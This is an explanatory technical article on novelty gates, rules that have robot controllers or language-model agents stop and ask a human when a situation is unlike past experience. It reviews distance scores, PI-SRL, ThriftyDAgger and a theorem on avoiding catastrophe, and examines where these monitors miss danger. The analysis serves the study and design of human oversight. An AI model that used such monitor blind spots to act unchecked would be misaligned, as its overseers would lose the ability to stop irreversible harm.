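# Distance from past experience as a danger signal for language-model agents

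## What a novelty gate is and what it assumes

A novelty gate is a rule for when an automated agent may act on its own. The agent compares its present situation with situations it has met before. If they are similar enough, it goes ahead; otherwise it stops, asks a person, or hands control to a simpler controller that people already trust. The idea comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Some errors are dangerous. For example, a program learning to hover a helicopter can crash it, so engineers wanted to keep learning programs close to conditions they could already handle.

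The same worry now applies to language-model agents. These are programs in which a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, reads instructions and calls tools that send email, edit files or buy things. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) observes that an agent that acts without permission can do harm that is hard to undo, while one that asks about everything defeats its purpose. A novelty gate is a simple policy between the two, under which the agent asks when the situation is unfamiliar. Whether the policy works depends on what "unfamiliar" means for text and on whether the unfamiliar situations are the dangerous ones.

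### The five parts

A gate compares a new situation with a *reference set*, which is either stored past cases or a body of data. To make the comparison, it represents each situation as a list of numbers, called an *encoding*. The comparison produces a single number, the *distance* or *score*. If that number exceeds a *threshold*, the gate triggers a *response*.

Suppose two numbers describe an agent's situation, and the agent has stored two cases that went well, (0, 0) and (1, 0). It measures straight-line distance and uses a threshold of 0.5. The first new situation is (1.2, 0.3). The closest stored case is (1, 0), at a distance of √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36, so the agent acts. The next situation is (2, 1), which is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 from that same case, so the agent asks. If it then stores (2, 1) with the answer, later situations within 0.5 of that point will pass the gate.

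Two published designs follow this pattern closely. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) gives a learning controller a memory of past states and actions, and lets a safe baseline controller take over when the nearest remembered state is too far away. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the baseline controller with a mentor who demonstrates the right action. The agent searches only the stored cases in which the mentor took the action it is evaluating, so a situation can be familiar for one action and unfamiliar for another.

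The toy example also shows that the result depends heavily on the encoding. Suppose the second coordinate is a length in metres, and someone starts recording it in decimetres. The situation (1.2, 0.3) becomes (1.2, 3), its distance from (1, 0) rises to about 3.01, and the agent asks for help although nothing in the world has changed. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, criticize straight-line distance for this even in the case of a cart balancing a pole, one of the simplest control problems.

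The threshold usually comes from the familiar data alone, so nobody has to collect unfamiliar examples first. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) sets it so that a high share of familiar inputs, such as 95%, passes. At 95%, the gate will stop about one familiar input in twenty by design. Setting the threshold this way uses no information about danger.

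The response "ask" can mean asking for permission or requesting a missing fact. Pochampally treats these as separate options, alongside acting and refusing. "May I permanently delete this file?" and "Which of the two files do you mean?" call for different replies, and the agent can't tell from a distance of 1.41 which question to ask.

### The scores

The score in the example was the **nearest-neighbour distance**. For a situation $x$, an encoding $E$ and a reference set $R$ it is

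$$d(x) = \min_{r \in R} \lVert E(x) - E(r) \rVert .$$

Many systems use the distance to the $k$-th closest case instead, so that one stray item in the reference set does not make everything near it count as familiar. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ with a reference set of 50,000 small images. The rule that assigns a distance to every pair of situations is called a *metric*. In mathematics, a metric must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, but Boult and colleagues require less, arguing that human judgements of similarity do not satisfy those rules.

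For text, the encoding is normally an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained neural network produces from the words. People often compare embeddings by **cosine similarity**, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} .$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It ignores length, so (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 even though they are one unit apart. Sun and colleagues first scale every embedding to length one. For such vectors $\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$, so straight-line distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order.

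**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a situation lies from the mean $\mu$ of the reference data, rescaled by how much those data vary in each direction. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix, which records that variation,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)} .$$

If the reference data have a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated, a one-unit step from the mean counts as 0.5 in the first direction and 10 in the second. With this rescaling, the choice between metres and decimetres no longer affects the distance. But the formula treats the data as one roughly oval cloud. If the data form two separate clusters, the mean can fall in the empty space between them, and a situation at that point scores zero even though it is unlike anything on record. A common fix is to fit one mean per category and use the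 smallest distance. With text, information can also be lost before the distance is measured, because a common method first averages the embeddings of all the words or word fragments in a passage. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a toy case in which familiar and unfamiliar sequences have identical averages, so the distance cannot distinguish them.

**Perplexity** works without an explicit list of stored cases. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) given the tokens before it, and for a text of $N$ tokens

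$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}) \right) .$$

If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A higher perplexity means the text is more surprising. The model's training data serve as the reference set here, but only through their effect on the network.

All of these can serve as an *out-of-distribution (OOD) score*, a number meant to rise as an input becomes less like the reference data.

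### How to tell whether a score works

Judging a gate as a safety device requires cases that somebody has labelled safe or unsafe. **Recall** is the share of unsafe cases that the gate stops, and the **false positive rate** is the share of safe cases that it stops wrongly:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} .$$

Here $TP$ counts unsafe cases stopped, $FN$ unsafe cases let through, $FP$ safe cases stopped and $TN$ safe cases let through. If 20 of 1,000 cases are unsafe, a gate with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 18 of them but also stops 49 of the 980 safe cases, so nearly three in four alarms are false. A person reviewing these alarms might start approving everything, even though the gate's rates look respectable.

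Both numbers change with the threshold. **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a score's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one. If two unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe cases score 0.5 and 0.3, the unsafe case scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that safe cases tend to score higher than unsafe ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) brought the measure into this line of work in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but they caution that it is poorly suited to situations where one class is much rarer than the other. That caution applies here because unsafe cases are usually the rare class.

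Published figures are also easy to misread. Sun and colleagues treat *familiar* inputs as the positive class, so a "false positive" in their tables is an unfamiliar image that the detector accepted as familiar, which a safety engineer would call a miss. Most AUROCs in the OOD literature measure how well a detector separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, on tests that contain no unsafe cases.

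### Three claims that are easy to merge

When a gate stops an agent, the score behind that decision is direct evidence only that the input is unlike past inputs. The designer usually also wants to conclude that the agent's judgement is less reliable on this input, and often that harm is likely, but each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

Error detection and OOD detection are easy to conflate because one score can do well at both. Hendrycks and Gimpel posed them as separate problems but used the same score for each, the probability that a classifier gives to its top label. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, this score reached an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting the network's mistakes and 0.96 for detecting images from outside the dataset.

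*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested that idea by simulating a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, and counting how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. In the most favourable setting, the unfamiliar images belong to categories the classifier has never seen, so it gets them all wrong. Even then, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most trials, because classifiers also err on familiar images. Rejecting unfamiliar images can also discard mostly correct answers. After a moderate increase in brightness, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so most of its answers on the brightened images were still right.

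Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that the best possible score for telling two sources of data apart is the density ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which is the input's probability under the unfamiliar source divided by its probability under the familiar one. That ratio contains no information about the task or how harmful a mistake would be. They also ranked fourteen methods by how well they detect foreign images and, separately, by how well they find the inputs on which a model does worse than the best achievable predictor. On photographs each labelled by about fifty people, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.18 for foreign images close to the originals and 0.04 for those far from them. On a set of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47, so the strength of the link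 depends on the data, and a designer cannot take it for granted.

The first claim also has a weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that distance between a network's internal features shows only whether the *features* are unusual, and a network keeps only the features that were useful in training. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

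The third claim, about harm, is the furthest from what the score measures. Harm depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, what it is about to do, and whether anyone can reverse it. Boult and colleagues define novelty as dissimilarity from all past experience above a threshold, and they use a separate function for *regret*, the extra loss that follows. *A2H* (2026), a protocol for agents that contact people, likewise has one trigger for low confidence in the next action and another for irreversible actions such as deleting a database. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), by the aviation researchers Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, draws slightly different lines. It distinguishes monitors for inputs unlike the training data, monitors for inputs the model handles badly, and monitors for departures from the declared operating conditions,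 such as weather or location. The first two match the first two claims. The last checks a boundary that people wrote down in advance, and crossing it does not necessarily lead to a safety problem.

### What has to be true of the world

A gate sees only whether a case is familiar. What matters is whether it is dangerous, and the two can combine in four ways.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The agent acts, rightly | The agent acts, and the gate has missed the danger |
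| **Unfamiliar** | The agent stops for nothing | The agent stops, rightly |

The gate works only if most cases are either known and safe or unknown and dangerous. García and Fernández assume half of this. Their risk function equals 0 for a known state and 1 for an unknown one, and they stipulate that every error state is unknown, so no known state can be dangerous. Plaut and colleagues make a weaker assumption, *local generalization*, that an action known to be safe in one state is nearly as safe in nearby states.

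"Most cases" needs careful reading because danger is rare. The two invented examples below each have 1,000 cases, 20 of them dangerous and 55 unfamiliar, and a gate that recognises unfamiliarity perfectly.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | 940 | 926 |
| Familiar and dangerous | 5 | 19 |
| Unfamiliar and safe | 40 | 54 |
| Unfamiliar and dangerous | 15 | 1 |
| Recall | 75% | 5% |
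| False positive rate | 4.1% | 5.5% |

In world B, 927 of the 1,000 cases still lie on the good diagonal, yet the gate does slightly worse than stopping the agent at random. The condition has to hold within each column, so most of the dangerous cases must be unfamiliar and most of the safe ones familiar. A better distance or encoding would not help in world B as long as the gate measures familiarity alone, because the problem is where the dangers are.

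### Why a language-model agent has no natural coordinates

For a vehicle or a machine, much of the encoding exists before anyone considers safety. In the cart-and-pole system that Boult and colleagues analyse, the controller receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A car has its position, heading and speed. Engineers may disagree about units and weights, but they agree on what the quantities are, and a small change in an angle is a small change in the physical situation.

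A language-model agent works in a loop. It reads its context, chooses an action such as a tool call, receives a result in text, and adds both to the context before choosing again. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) defines the agent's state as the task prompt plus the accumulated history of actions, tool outputs and observations. This history grows at every step. In the settings listed in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), it can include file contents and records of edits for programming agents, database replies for agents that call outside services, and accessibility trees (structured descriptions of what is on a screen) for agents that operate a browser or a desktop. There is no unit for measuring how far a database reply is from an edited file.

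Counting changed words does not give a novelty gate the measure of distance it needs. In one of Pochampally's paired scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can move a thumbnail to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The two tool calls differ in a single setting. Renaming every file would change far more of the text but might not change anything that matters.

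Part of an agent's situation may also never appear in the transcript. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, describe an agent working in a company's digital workspace, where the true state may include millions of files, along with service configurations and system logs. All of that generally can't fit in a model's context, and the agent sees only the replies to its own actions. Some replies contain almost no information. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of a file deletion that changes the environment but returns no informative output. Two workspaces, one with a backup and one without, can therefore produce identical transcripts, and every distance between those transcripts will be zero. Boult and colleagues call this kind of change *imperceptible novelty*, and a gate that reads only the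 transcript cannot respond to it.

Plaut and colleagues' theory allows for language-model agents. The state can be any encoding of the agent's situation, and the agent doesn't need the encoding itself, only a way to find the distance to the nearest stored case. They acknowledge that this is still "far from trivial". For text, the usual substitute is the distance between embeddings. If a network learned its embeddings by predicting or matching text, there is no particular reason to expect it to place a recoverable deletion far from a permanent one.

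## Distance-based caution in robots and simulated control

A novelty gate is most likely to work in control engineering, where most of the encoding is already done. García and Fernández built one of the simplest versions, and their experiments show how well the method can perform and how heavily it relies on assumptions.

### PI-SRL, step by step

The algorithm PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning) starts from a baseline controller that does a job safely but not well. The baseline for parking a car, for instance, takes the long way round an obstacle. PI-SRL then looks for better behaviour while trying to avoid crashes.

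The algorithm keeps a memory of cases. Each case holds a state $s_j$, the action the agent took there, and a value $V(s_j)$, which estimates the total reward that follows. For a new state $s$, the algorithm finds the closest stored state by straight-line distance $d$ and computes a risk:

$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s, s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold. The function has no middle values, so a state just inside the threshold counts as no riskier than one the agent has visited a hundred times.

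In the first stage, the algorithm copies the baseline controller, starting with an empty memory. At each step, if the risk is 0, the agent repeats the action of the nearest case. If the risk is 1, the baseline controller picks the action, and the algorithm stores the state and action as a new case. Once the memory exceeds a size limit, the algorithm deletes the cases it uses least. In the parking task, the agent took almost every action from memory after 40 to 50 trials, and the car hit nothing during this stage.

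García and Fernández tried copying the baseline on a simulated helicopter by recording everything it did. They stored 600,000 cases from 100 episodes, but the copy crashed continually because small copying errors carried the helicopter into regions where even the nearest case was far away. PI-SRL avoids this by calling the baseline in those states and storing the baseline's actions.

The second stage explores. In a known state, the agent takes the nearest case's action plus a little random noise, which it draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. In an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the agent is back among known states. After each episode, the algorithm updates its memory only if the total reward came within 5% of the best episode so far. For each known state in such an episode it computes

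$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward the agent just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. A positive $\delta$ means the noisy action turned out better than expected, so it replaces the stored action. Unknown states from the episode become new cases.

The reference set therefore moves as the agent learns. In the parking task, the agent first shortened the long route, which brought the car closer to the obstacle. It then found a shorter route on the other side and eventually dropped the old route from memory.

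### Where the threshold comes from

García and Fernández set the threshold by running the baseline once, recording the states $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ it passes through, and taking the mean distance between successive states:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} d(s_i, s_{i+1}).$$

A state counts as known if it lies within about one ordinary control step of a remembered state. This rule was applied to four simulated tasks.

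| Task | State variables | Threshold | Maximum number of cases | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 3 | 0.01 | 207 | Hitting a wall or the obstacle |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 0.02 | 12,572 | Pole tilts past 12° or cart leaves the track |
| Helicopter hovering | 12 | 0.3 | 49,735 | Crash |
| Running a company | 12 | 100 | 513 | Bankruptcy |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, and a value from one task can't be used in another. Even within a task, the threshold depends on how distances are scaled. The car moves half a metre per step, so a threshold of 0.01 cannot be in metres, and the coordinates were presumably rescaled first.

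The rule also doesn't account for where crashes happen. García and Fernández warn that a wrong setting can make the algorithm classify an unknown state as known, which could cause damage. They describe their settings as heuristics and support them with experiments, but give no bound on the probability of a crash.

### What PI-SRL achieved

They compared PI-SRL with an evolutionary method and a risk-sensitive method. The evolutionary method, which had won the helicopter event of a 2009 competition, evolves neural networks from copies of safe controllers. The risk-sensitive method learns the probability of ending in failure and trades it off against reward. It has to fail repeatedly to learn that probability, and in the company simulator it went bankrupt too rarely to learn anything about bankruptcy. Distance has an advantage here because it requires no examples of failure.

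PI-SRL's results depended heavily on the amount of noise, $\sigma$. Over 500 parking trials, PI-SRL with $\sigma = 0.0009$ had no collisions but barely improved on the baseline. With $\sigma = 0.09$ it earned the highest reward of any method but averaged 78.8 collisions, about one in every six trials. With $\sigma = 0.9$ it had more collisions and a lower reward than with $\sigma = 0.09$.

The helicopter results follow the same pattern. Rewards in this task are negative, so closer to zero is better. Over 5,000 episodes, a noise level of $\sigma = 0.0009$ produced no crashes and a total reward of −180 million. Ten times as much noise improved the total to −76 million but led to some crashes. The evolutionary method had a slightly better total, −71 million, but crashed far more often. In pole balancing and the company simulator, PI-SRL at its best noise setting earned more reward and failed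 less often than both other methods.

This is a good record, though the failure-free runs were the ones in which the agent learned little. The gate reduced failures during exploration but did not make exploration safe.

### The assumption that error states are unfamiliar

PI-SRL assumes that every error state lies in unknown space. This is reasonable at the start, because the memory comes from a controller that doesn't crash. Some experiments show what happens when the assumption weakens.

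In pole balancing, parts of the initial known region lay close to the states where the pole falls, so a small change to an action was enough to enter those states. In the high-noise runs, 126 of 243 failures came in the first 4,000 of 12,000 trials. The failure rate then fell as the known region moved away from those states, because the reward favours an upright pole and a centred cart. García and Fernández conclude that the number of failures depends on the distance between the known region and the error states. They write that if the two share a boundary, the algorithm will often enter error states while exploring.

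PI-SRL also started the helicopter task with memories from worse controllers. With a memory from a controller that crashed occasionally, it still reached near-optimal flight, but after more crashes. With a memory from one that crashed in nearly every episode, it got stuck at a poor level of performance. The distance calculation was the same as before, but in these runs a known state was no longer known to be safe.

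The most telling test, I would argue on the authors' own numbers, involved no exploration at all.

They set $\sigma$ to 0 and tripled the random disturbance in the car's steering, from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3. Using the same memory with which it had previously parked without a collision, the car now hit the wall repeatedly. The stored actions and the baseline both came from the setting with less disturbance, and neither was reliable after the increase.

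### ThriftyDAgger: separate scores for novelty and risk

A robot arm that threads a ring over a post passes through the same tight spot in every demonstration. The spot is familiar, but a slight misalignment there still ruins the attempt. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had such bottlenecks in mind when they designed the gate in *ThriftyDAgger*, which hands control to a human when the robot needs help. The robot's neural network learns by copying a human's actions, and the human's corrections then become training data.

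Novelty here does not come from searching a memory. Hoque and colleagues train five networks on different random resamples of the human's data and measure how much their proposed actions disagree. If $\pi_i(s)_k$ is component $k$ of the action that network $i$ proposes, and an action has $m$ components, then

$$\text{Novelty}(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \operatorname{Var}_i\left[\pi_i(s)_k\right].$$

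Where the human gave many examples, the networks tend to agree. Where there were none, nothing in the data forces them to.

The risk score comes from a separate network, $\hat{Q}$, which estimates the discounted chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\text{Risk}(s, a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s, a).$$

Training pushes $\hat{Q}$ towards 1 in goal states and, everywhere else, towards 0.9999 times its estimate for the next step. A ring wedged against the side of the post should therefore get a high risk score even if the robot has encountered that state many times. Unlike novelty, this score needs data on outcomes, so the robot has to make test runs and sometimes fail.

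The robot calls the human if either the novelty score or the risk score exceeds its threshold. The novelty check also catches states where the risk score may be unreliable, because a learned risk estimate can be trusted only near its training data. The robot resumes control once its proposed action is close to the human's and the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, the median risk over states the robot has visited.

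The human sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may request help, and this determines the thresholds for asking. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of its score over the states the robot has already visited. In the ring task, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The budget roughly fixes how often the robot asks, but it does not limit how much danger the robot misses. If 5% of the states are dangerous, a 1% budget is too small to cover them.

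### Removing one score at a time

Hoque and colleagues tested the system in simulation on the ring task and on stacking blocks. They also tested versions without one of the scores, and a version in which a human watched continuously and decided when to step in. The human's share of training steps below is calculated from their published totals for the ring task.

| Version | Ring task, robot alone | Ring task, human on call | Human's share of training steps | Block stacking, robot alone |
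|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 73/100 | 20/20 | 42% | 52/100 |
| Without novelty | 49/100 | 12/20 | 26% | 8/100 |
| Without risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 9% | 31/100 |
| Human decides | 57/100 | 20/20 | 17% | 56/100 |

Removing either the novelty score or the risk score made performance worse. Part of the gap may reflect teaching time, since the human was in control for 42% of training with the full system and only 9% with the version without risk. But teaching time can't explain all of it, because the version without novelty got far more teaching than the version without risk, and did no better on the ring task and much worse at stacking blocks.

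The physical test used a surgical robot that routed a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided only by camera images. After training, the robot succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 of 15 when a human had chosen when to intervene during training and none when it had been trained by plain imitation. When a human was available to help, it succeeded every time.

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, and the participants found 33 pairs of cards. With the next best automatic gate, the figures were 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs. That gate predicts how far the robot's action will differ from the human's, but a large difference can be harmless when the arm is moving through empty space.

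### Later tests on harder problems

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, compared disagreement between networks with a human's decisions in a driving simulator and found mismatches. When the car in front suddenly turned, the human judged that intervention was needed, but the disagreement score did not flag the safety violation. The score still triggered a request for help on a curve that a more practised agent could handle. Their alternative learns to predict when a human would intervene, and they report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in human takeover cost and learning efficiency.

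Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, tried ThriftyDAgger on a physical arm with a large pretrained control network. After two rounds of corrections, the arm's success rate fell from 65% to 55% at stacking blocks, but rose from 20% to 25% at putting a marker in a cup, from 35% to 50% at moving bread, and from 75% to 80% at emptying a basket. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so one attempt changes it by five points. They also found that ThriftyDAgger's gate often fired during runs that were going well. Their own gate tracks an estimate of task progress and calls for help when progress drops or stalls. With it, the arm reached 80%, 40%, 45% and 90% on the same tasks, in that order. They acknowledge that this gate reacts only after something has started to go wrong, which limits its use where failures have serious consequences.

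Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) note in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that recent control networks can often handle brief and mild novelty, especially after training on very large datasets, which may be one reason for the false alarms. Their failure predictor therefore looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row and combines this with uncertainty about the next action. This matters for language-model agents, whose training data are broader still, because unfamiliarity predicts failure less well the more an agent can do outside its recorded cases.

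### The same premise in other systems

Serrano, Morales and Hernandez-Leal (2019), in *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity*, describe an algorithm that stores known risky states and assigns more risk to a new state the more closely it resembles them. In PI-SRL, by contrast, resemblance to past experience is a sign of safety. The method works on discrete states and needs some known dangers to start from. Serrano and colleagues say it generalizes only as long as similar states carry similar risk.

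*Anomalous State Sequence Modeling to Enhance Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Kweider, Abou Kassem and Sandouk, 2024) presents AnoSeqs, a method that judges risk from short sequences of states instead of single states. An agent first explores a simulator, where accidents do no harm. A neural network then learns to compress and reconstruct the sequences that ended safely, and its reconstruction error on a new sequence serves as the risk score. When the score exceeds the 95th percentile of the error on safe sequences, the agent in the target environment loses reward in proportion to the score. This penalty affects what the agent learns, but the agent keeps control even when the score is high.

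The gains were modest. On a running task with a speed limit, safety penalties fell by 11%, but reward also fell, by 17%. In a driving simulator, penalties fell by 22% and reward by about 5%. On a navigation task, the average penalty went from 53.1 to 52.9, a change far smaller than the variation between runs. Kweider and colleagues also found that raising the threshold eventually made the agent behave like one with no safety score.

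Researchers still apply this premise to robots that can damage themselves. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to estimate whether a humanoid robot can still avoid a fall, and treats a state as unrecoverable if the monitor remains highly uncertain about it after training.

### The conditions behind the successes

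Most of these systems worked with few variables. PI-SRL's tasks had three to twelve, and the ring task had 51. The cable-routing robot is an exception, since each of its images contains 12,288 numbers, but Hoque and colleagues measured disagreement between networks trained on that one task, not distance between images. Distance to stored cases is harder to adapt to inputs this large, and Cai and colleagues observe that such measures work poorly when observations have many dimensions.

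People had also chosen the variables and their scales. García and Fernández used straight-line distance only in domains where earlier researchers had used it successfully, and they left learning a better distance to others.

PI-SRL also requires reasonably smooth dynamics, meaning that nearby states call for similar actions and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Steering angles usually meet these conditions, but tool calls often don't, as the file-deletion example from *DelegationBench* showed.

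Finally, these methods needed a safe fallback. PI-SRL's baseline must give sensible actions in the unfamiliar states where the gate calls it, and García and Fernández note that such a controller may not exist in every domain. In the simulated ring task, the simulation paused until the human pressed a key. A helicopter in flight can't pause like this, but a language-model agent can often wait for an answer before it sends an email or deletes a file, provided the gate fires before the tool call.

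## When distance can bound the chance of disaster

García and Fernández offered no bound on the probability of a crash, but Plaut and colleagues prove one for an agent that can always stop and ask a mentor. Their proof relies on specific properties of the distance, so it would apply to a distance between texts only if that distance had the same properties.

### What the theorem promises

An agent acts for $T$ steps. At step $t$ it sees a state $s_t$, a list of $n$ numbers, and chooses one of finitely many actions. If it asks for help, the mentor demonstrates the action $\pi^m(s_t)$. A catastrophe is any error that nobody can repair. The payoff $\mu_t(s, a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ avoids a catastrophe, provided none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe.

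The agent never observes the payoffs. Plaut and colleagues think this is realistic, because people see whether a disaster happened but not how probable it was. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers. It needs them because, if one untried action leads to permanently good results and another to permanently bad ones, it can't safely find out which is which by trial and error.

The theorem compares the agent with the mentor. *Regret* is the risk the agent adds by not acting as the mentor would, summed over all steps. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step shrink, which is too weak here because an added risk of one in a thousand per step leaves a 37% chance of avoiding disaster over 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues require both the *total* regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows. The mentor doesn't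 have to be perfect, but an agent with a careless mentor may end up about as careless.

### Local generalization

Local generalization limits what the agent can lose by reusing an answer. For some constant $L$ and every pair of states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\left| \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s')) \right| \le L \lVert s - s' \rVert .$$

Both payoffs are for acting in the current state $s$. One is for the action the mentor would choose there, and the other is for the action the mentor chose in $s'$. If $L = 0.5$ and the two states are 0.02 apart, reusing the action from $s'$ lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by at most one percentage point.

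The assumption excludes any state in which the mentor's choice is safe but copying the mentor's choice from a nearby state would be disastrous. Nearby states can still differ in how dangerous they are, and the inequality holds even in a state that is dangerous whatever anyone does.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, derive the assumption from a more familiar one. Suppose that each action's payoff changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that the mentor always picks the best action. Then reusing the mentor's answer from a situation at distance $d$ loses at most $2Ld$. The old action can do up to $Ld$ worse in the new situation than it did in the old one, and the mentor's new choice can do up to $Ld$ better than it would have in the old one.

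The inequality can fail for text. In the earlier example, two workspaces have identical transcripts, but only one has a backup. The distance between the transcripts is zero, so the permitted loss is zero too. A mentor who can see the backups would answer differently for each workspace, so no value of $L$ makes the inequality true. Plaut and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agent observes the whole state. If the transcripts differ slightly, say by 0.01, and reusing the action turns certain safety into certain disaster, then $L$ must be at least 100. The theorem still applies, but its bound on added risk is proportional to $L$, so with $L = 100$ it is 100 times as large as with $L = 1$. The bound on the number of questions doesn't change.

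### The algorithm

The algorithm combines a novelty gate with an ordinary learning program. At each step:

1. The learning program proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If there is none within the threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state together with the answer.
4. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action. With probability $k/T$ it also asks what the mentor would have done, but uses the answer only to train the learning program.

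In the version Plaut and colleagues spell out, the learning program keeps a weight for each candidate policy. After a random check, it lowers the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor.

Suppose the mentor chose "archive" at (0, 0) and "delete" at (1, 0), and the threshold is 0.3. If the learning program proposes deleting at (0.9, 0.1), the agent can do so without asking, because the nearest "delete" case is 0.14 away. If the program proposes archiving there, the agent has to ask, because the nearest "archive" case is 0.91 away.

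The reference set contains only states in which the mentor answered. Unlike a PI-SRL agent, this agent never stores the results of its own experiments, so a thousand uneventful deletions add nothing to the set. That seems right when disasters are rare, because an action with a 1% chance of causing one usually turns out fine.

### Why the added risk shrinks

When the gate makes the agent ask, the agent takes the mentor's action and adds no risk. When the agent acts alone, it adds risk only if its proposal differs from what the mentor would have done. In that case, the gate has found a stored state within $\varepsilon$ in which the mentor took the proposed action, so local generalization limits the loss to $L\varepsilon$.

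If the learning program makes at most $R$ wrong proposals on average, the total added risk is at most

$$L \, \varepsilon \, R .$$

Distance limits how much harm each mistake can do, but not the number of mistakes. To limit $R$, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too flexible, and that the states don't concentrate too heavily in a few places. They can drop the assumption about the states if the class meets a stricter condition. Under these assumptions, $R$ grows roughly like $T/k$, times a logarithmic factor, so more random checks mean fewer mistakes.

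Counting the questions takes a different argument. Random checks account for $k$ of them on average. Wrong proposals lead to at most $R$ more. In the remaining cases the agent asked and the mentor confirmed the proposal. Consider all the confirmed "delete" states. No two of them can lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, because the earlier one would have made the later one familiar and the agent wouldn't have asked. Mathematicians call such a set a *packing*, and only a limited number of points can fit into a bounded region this way. If the states span a region of diameter $D$ and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, the total number of questions is at most on the order of

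$$k + R + |\mathcal{A}| \left( \frac{D}{\varepsilon} \right)^{n} .$$

The argument has to treat each action separately, because two stored states can be closer together than $\varepsilon$. For example, if the program wrongly proposes archiving in a state very close to a stored "delete" case, the agent asks, is told "delete", and stores a near-duplicate of that case.

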